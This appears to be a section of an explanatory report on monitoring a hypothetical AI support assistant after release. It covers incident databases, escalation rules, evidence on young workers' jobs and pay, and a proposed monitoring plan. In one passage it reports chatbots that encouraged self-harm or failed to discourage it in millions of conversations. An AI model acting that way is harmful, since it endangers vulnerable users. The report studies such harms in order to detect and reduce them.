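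The vendor could learn more by selling the assistant in only one region at first, perhaps for a year, and comparing support workers' pay there with pay elsewhere. The comparison would be imperfect because support workers can answer calls from anywhere, rivals could sell in both regions, and employers elsewhere might use the coming release as a threat in pay talks. A better plan might also limit the assistant's tasks. The assistant would answer routine questions at first, and retailers would leave disputed bills to people until the regional trial had covered at least one full round of pay talks.

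## Monitoring after release and reopening the assessment

The MIT AI Risk Repository classes the overwhelming majority of recorded AI incidents as arising after deployment. Once retailers use the hypothetical assistant, the assessor can draw on customer complaints, news stories, and payroll records of hiring, departures and pay, as well as forecasts. But these sources are much better at detecting some harms than others. A newspaper may report a burnt hand, but a fall in support workers' pay would appear only in labour statistics, with nothing to link it to the assistant.

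### What incident databases record

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported harms from AI. Members of the public and experts submit reports, mostly news stories. Several reports may describe the same incident. By October 2025 it contained about 1,200 incidents.

MIT's tracker adds harm ratings to these records. A language model reads the reports on each incident and rates the harm in 13 categories, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. One incident can count in several categories. Ten of the categories come from an older classification, and the tracker's developers added psychological harm, harm to people's knowledge and beliefs, and child sexual exploitation. Saeri and colleagues had their Delphi panel forecast harms on a similar five-level scale.

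The ratings are rough. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' eventual consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. The models are therefore a reasonable substitute for human raters, but neither the models nor the humans are necessarily accurate, and a difference of one level between two incidents may mean very little.

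The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* rates one incident at a time, which is a more serious limitation for the support workers. It states that it therefore doesn't capture diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as labour displacement.

### Why a count of reports isn't a measure of risk

Even for accidents, the number of reports can be a poor guide to the number of harms. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this for self-driving cars by comparing the AI Incident Database with California's official records. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days, and to report each year how far the cars have driven.

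The database had at most 4 incidents in any month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.12, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together, and allowing for delays of up to six months didn't produce a significant match. The researchers also sorted each month into a phase, such as "rapid expansion", and the two records agreed 15% of the time, compared with about 10% by chance. Part of the mismatch may arise because the database also includes crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas with a human supervisor. But a regulator who had only the database would have missed most of the collisions in California.

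The number of incidents in the database was roughly flat. Based on the official mileage figures, the number per million miles seemed to fall as companies drove further, but the decline wasn't statistically significant.

Suppose reporters write about one in a thousand of the customers harmed by the invented assistant. It harms about 6,200 people in its first year, so the database would eventually gain around six incidents from that year, most of them from the last three months. Reports on self-driving cars reached the database an average of 170 days after the event. With a similar delay, most of these six incidents would appear in the assistant's second year.

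*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate three things that a raw count combines: how often harm is reported, how widely people use the system, and how often each use does harm. The analyst first writes a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period. For the assistant, this might be "Of the conversations each month in which customers ask about product safety, how many contain a dangerous answer?" The analyst then estimates exposure and harm separately and compares how fast each is growing.

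Mengesha and colleagues tried this on chatbots and self-harm. OpenAI had disclosed that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, and had published figures on how well its models responded. The researchers assumed that other chatbots and their users were similar. They estimated that US conversations in which people sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The number of harmful conversations therefore rose by about two thirds, while their share fell from 60% to 33%. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, which were not enough to work out either trend.

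The estimates depend heavily on one company's figures and don't cover teenagers on companion apps, who feature in many of the best-known cases. Mengesha and colleagues gave only a 59% chance that the trend was really improving, and assigned most of the remaining probability to "unclassifiable".

Their labels also need careful reading. In the basic version of the scheme, a harm is "mitigating" if use is growing while the harm per use is flat or falling. The invented assistant's harm would get this label after a year in which the number of people harmed each month rose from 10 to 4,000, because the error rate stayed the same. Mengesha and colleagues therefore warn readers to look at the underlying numbers. They also recommend surveys and companies' own data, instead of incident reports, for harms that are very common, or too private or diffuse for anyone to report.

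Compulsory reporting would help, but few companies are required to report. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the EU and California had AI-specific reporting duties, with New York's to follow in 2027. The EU's rules cover high-risk systems and the most advanced general-purpose models, and the two state laws cover a handful of leading developers. None of these rules would require the vendor of the invented assistant to report.

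### When an incident should set off an alarm

Escalation rules determine which incidents a company must report to a regulator, or a regulator to other countries. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined whether such rules, as they stood in April 2026, would catch the incidents they should. They first built a framework of eight criteria, borrowing from public health, finance and nuclear safety. The criteria include whether AI helped cause the harm, whether the incident is part of a pattern, how severe it is, whether it has crossed borders and whether the damage is permanent. Under this framework, some events, such as the theft of a model, trigger escalation before anyone is hurt.

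The team then applied the criteria to ten documented incidents and varied the details to see when the result would change. Five incidents triggered a full escalation, two triggered a lower-level alert, and three triggered neither. The framework worked well for a state-sponsored cyberattack, where the event was distinct and AI's role was clear.

Harms made up of many small events were much harder to catch. At the peak, people used the chatbot Grok to make about 6,700 nonconsensual sexual images an hour. One image might rate 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity, while millions together rate 4 or 5. OpenAI's figures implied that about 500,000 people a week showed signs of serious mental distress while using ChatGPT, but no single conversation would have justified an alarm. The team's framework caught both cases by grouping events with the same root cause. EU rules require banks to group their computer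 failures this way, but California's AI law refers to "a single incident" and doesn't provide for grouping.

Even after grouping, neither case reached level 4 in any category when the team applied the scale's numerical descriptions. Each scored 3 in several categories, but the scale had no way to combine those scores and no description that fitted emotional dependence or lost dignity. The decision to escalate therefore seems to have depended partly on the assessors' judgment. The same problem would arise in assessing harm to a support worker who loses some pay, respect and leverage, because each loss might look moderate by itself.

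Gomez and colleagues also criticise the laws' thresholds. California's threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, which leaves out a data breach that seriously distresses 10,000 people. The EU definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, but a developer can't easily turn that into something its engineers can count.

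The most useful idea from Gomez and colleagues is a way to monitor what they call standing conditions, which are continuing harms with no clear beginning or end. These harms are hard to monitor with an alarm, because one triggered by their mere presence would never stop and one that required a distinct event would never go off. Banks handle a similar problem with fraud by comparing losses with a normal level and acting when they exceed a set tolerance. Gomez and colleagues propose the same approach for AI. Developers would agree on definitions, measure continuously instead of publishing occasional snapshots, and report any abnormal change in how common or severe a harm is, or in who suffers it.

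The study's examples are psychological harm and manipulation, but a fall in pay also fits the description. The baseline would matter a lot. Suppose pay falls 2% every quarter, and the alarm sounds only if pay drops more than 3% below the previous quarter. After two years, pay would be down 15% and the alarm would never have sounded. An alarm that compared pay with its level before release would have sounded in the second quarter.

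Gomez and colleagues also propose vulnerability modifiers, which would raise an incident's severity rating when the people affected are easier to hurt. A sexual deepfake of a child is worse than one of an adult, and a chatbot that agrees with a delusion does more damage to someone with psychosis. Some developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental illness, but they don't use this information to rate incidents. For the support workers, a modifier could give more weight to a pay cut for someone with no savings. It would work roughly like an equity weight, without requiring assessors to put a price on the harm. Gomez and colleagues leave the size of the modifiers to later work. They also judged only ten incidents, using their own framework, and other assessors might have reached different results.

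### What has happened to jobs and pay

Labour statistics can show harms that nobody would report as incidents. The best-known recent evidence comes from ADP, an American payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the same group of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, which had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, then divided the ranking into fifths.

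Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, so the data don't show widespread job losses from AI. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, singles out software developers and customer service representatives as groups in which young workers lost ground.

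The decline came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people. Separations, which include dismissals and resignations, fell at least as much among young workers in exposed jobs as among those in other jobs. The decline was steepest where people use AI to do a task for them, and absent where they mainly use it to help them do the task.

Other factors could explain at least part of the gap. Exposed jobs employ more graduates, and after Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for education, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. (This adjustment may remove some of AI's real effect, since language models are good at the knowledge people learn from textbooks.) Exposed jobs also boomed early in the pandemic, so some decline was likely anyway. But by late 2022 they had returned to their earlier position relative to other jobs, and they continued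 to fall. Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates changed almost nothing.

The firms in the sample are larger than average, which may matter more. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a national survey. The survey gap was too small to distinguish from zero. Results from the two sources matched closely for professional, information and financial services, but not for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted the survey may explain some of the difference.

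A Danish study reached a more reassuring result. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including customer support, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared AI chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after ChatGPT's release. Two years after the release, chatbots had not changed average earnings or hours by more than 2%. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't.

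This is good evidence that using a chatbot hadn't hurt or enriched the average user by December 2024, when the data end. It is weaker evidence about the kind of harm in the invented example, where a support worker can lose $10,000 because her employer could buy the assistant, even if the employer never does. Pay would then fall at workplaces with and without the assistant, so a comparison between them would find no effect. The Danish data also predate the much more capable systems that companies could buy in 2025 and 2026.

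Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether the American pattern was unusual. Using public data on employment by industry, they measured how far young workers' employment in exposed industries had fallen behind that in other industries, then subtracted the same gap for workers aged 35 to 44. They found a relative decline of about 16%. The same calculation gave 15% for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and 18% for the 2008–2009 recession, both long before generative AI. In those recessions, however, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs, whereas this time their numbers held steady or grew. A separate household survey gave a relative decline of 12% by one method and 2% by another. Meng and Chen conclude that young people probably have less access to these jobs, but that they can't tell from the data whether AI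 is responsible.

| Study | Data | Comparison | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US payrolls, to June 2026 | Workers aged 22 to 25 in more and less exposed jobs | Employment 19% lower than if it had kept pace | Smaller gap in national surveys and after adjusting for education |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish survey and official records, to December 2024 | Chatbot users and similar non-users | No effect on pay or hours above 2% | Misses changes that affect both groups |
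| Meng and Chen | US public data, to late 2025 and September 2026 | Young and older workers, in exposed and other jobs | Relative decline of about 16%, similar to past recessions | Can't observe which employers use AI |

Other research is just as divided. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites one US study that found rising employment in exposed sectors and another that found less hiring of young workers, though some of that decline may predate ChatGPT. ILO's *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (2026) reviews evidence from seven countries and finds that large-scale job displacement remains limited. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls claims of harm to particular groups premature.

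That last judgment seems right if "harm" means harm that someone has proved AI caused. An assessor needs less proof than that to reopen an assessment. The decline in young workers' prospects appears in more than one dataset, and in the payroll data it is still growing. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, but reopening an assessment takes little effort, so it makes sense to do it on weaker evidence than a ban would require.

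### Pay gaps that the averages miss

In the payroll data so far, pay has changed much less than hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay growth between more and less exposed jobs among workers of any age. Their figures exclude bonuses and overtime, and employers are usually slow to cut wages.

Average pay can also be misleading when employers stop hiring beginners. If a support team has two beginners on $30,000 and two veterans on $50,000, the average is $40,000. If one beginner leaves and the employer doesn't replace her, the average rises to about $43,300, although nobody has had a raise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this by looking separately at people who stayed with the same employer and people who had just joined. Among those who stayed, base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but the difference was small and not specific to young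 workers.

A person who never gets the job has no wage in these records. The gap may therefore be opening between young people who get a first job in an exposed occupation and those who don't, which a pay survey of employees can't measure. It may also affect women more, since they work in jobs that are more exposed at every age, and the payroll data show steeper average declines for young women than for young men.

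These findings suggest that a monitoring plan for the invented assistant built around the $10,000 fall in pay would miss the early effects. If employers respond as the American firms seem to have done, they will stop advertising for new support workers long before they cut anyone's salary.

### Why a trend can't be charged to one product

Suppose support workers' pay does fall by $4 billion a year, as in the invented example. To attribute the loss to the vendor, the assessor would first have to show that AI caused it, rather than a recession or a move to overseas call centres. She would then have to divide AI's share of the loss among all the companies that sell it.

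The available data are weak on both steps. ADP gives researchers anonymous firm records, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't match them to data on which firms use AI. The Danish survey did identify users, but it mainly compares people who use any chatbot with people who use none. Meng and Chen say that answering the question would take records of each employer's decisions to recruit, replace and dismiss, linked to its earlier use of AI.

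Even with perfect records, the right way to divide the loss would depend on what the figure is for. If the assistant handles half of the support conversations that go through AI, dividing the loss by market share makes the vendor responsible for $2 billion. But if rivals would take over 95% of its business after a withdrawal, the vendor's presence adds only 5% of that, or $100 million. The first figure might suit a levy that pays for retraining, and the second is more relevant to deciding whether to withdraw the product. An assessor should report both and say what each is for.

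AI companies hold some of the missing evidence. Anthropic publishes an index that estimates which occupations' tasks people bring to its Claude models, and whether they hand over the task or work on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the index to separate exposed jobs by these two kinds of use. Among workers aged 22 to 25, a one-standard-deviation increase in handing over tasks was associated with about 10 percentage points less employment growth, while working with the model showed no clear relationship. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs also fell most, by about 19%, in the states that use Claude most. Researchers couldn't have found either pattern using an exposure score calculated from job descriptions.

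But this data comes from one company and covers only its own customers. The release behind the main results covered only Claude's consumer app, so it left out businesses that build the model into their software, as the invented vendor does, though later releases include them. Claude itself classifies the conversations. A conversation about a customer's bill also doesn't reveal whether a person used to answer such questions. Humlum and Vestergaard point out that their survey covers every brand of chatbot and includes people who don't use one. The two sources work best together, because the company's data shows what people do with the system and official records show what happens to their pay.

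A US Senate bill from Mark Warner and Josh Hawley would make major companies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *The AI Jobs Panic Is Still Waiting on the Evidence* (2026). But if firms are adjusting mainly by not hiring, a count of layoffs would miss most of the change. A rule that also covered unfilled vacancies would be more informative, although employers might disagree about why a post was left empty.

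### A monitoring plan for the invented assistant

The vendor should collect its baseline before the first retailer switches the assistant on. It doesn't have payroll records, but as a condition of sale it could require each retailer to supply anonymous figures on hiring, departures and pay in its support teams, both for the two years before release and afterwards. It would have to use public statistics for employers that don't buy the assistant.

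The thresholds in this plan are invented, like the assistant.

| Indicator | Baseline | Break down by | Reopen the assessment when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations a month | The first month | Retailer and type of question | Volume is four times its level at the last review |
| Dangerous answers | Rate in test conversations | First or second language | The rate doubles for any group |
| New hires with no experience | Two years before release | Age and starting pay | Hiring falls 10% further than in comparison jobs |
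| Pay of the same workers over time | Two years before release | Low, middle and high earners | Pay falls 3% behind comparison jobs |
| Disputed bills that people handle | Share before release | Retailer | The share halves |
| Recognition and leverage | Survey before release | Occupation and experience | Scores fall by a tenth |

The assessor should choose comparison jobs with similar pay and schooling that AI affects less, perhaps dental assistants. Schooling matters because adjusting for education halved the gap in the American payroll data. If the vendor releases the assistant in stages, regions that don't have it yet provide a second comparison. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which uses ADP's payroll data to track employment by age and exposure to AI, could show whether a fall in hiring is specific to support work or part of a wider trend.

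The pay threshold is a drop of $1,200 on a salary of $40,000, about an eighth of the eventual loss. If pay fell in direct proportion to use, it would reach this threshold in the ninth month. Because pay is negotiated yearly, the drop would probably appear later, so the plan also tracks hiring and disputed bills, which can change within weeks.

The vendor needs a larger sample to monitor dangerous answers than it needed for the first release. In 300,000 conversations, a reviewer would expect 3 dangerous answers at the original rate and 6 at double the rate, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. In 3 million conversations, the reviewer would expect 30 and 60, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Reading 3 million conversations at a minute each would take 50,000 hours, so the vendor would need automated screening, with people checking what it flags and a random sample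 of what it doesn't. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count events that could have caused harm as incidents too. Under that definition, the vendor would log a dangerous answer even if the customer ignored it.

Reviewing the assistant each time its use quadruples would catch problems much sooner than an annual review. With steady growth from 1 million to 400 million conversations a month, reviews would be triggered in months 4, 7 and 10. By the end of those months, the assistant would have harmed about 100, 490 and 2,260 customers. An annual review would start after it had harmed about 6,200. If use grew by only 10% a month, it would take more than a year to quadruple, so the plan should also set a maximum of 12 months between reviews. A new version, a new power such as issuing refunds, or a large price cut should also reopen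 the assessment, regardless of volume.

A review that takes three months would finish just as the next one fell due. The vendor could avoid this by adding no new retailers until each review is complete. It should write that rule into its contracts before launch and name someone outside the sales department who can enforce it.

Reopening the assessment means revising the estimates as well as checking for new complaints. Before release, the assessor put a 15% chance on the whole pathway, in which the assistant's skill leads to reorganised work and then to lower pay. Suppose that by month 7 no support worker has taken a pay cut, but the assistant is clearly settling disputed bills and half the retailers have stopped hiring beginners. The first step, which she had put at 50%, is now certain, and she might raise the second from 60% to 80%. With the third still at 50%, the chance of the whole pathway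 rises to 1 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.
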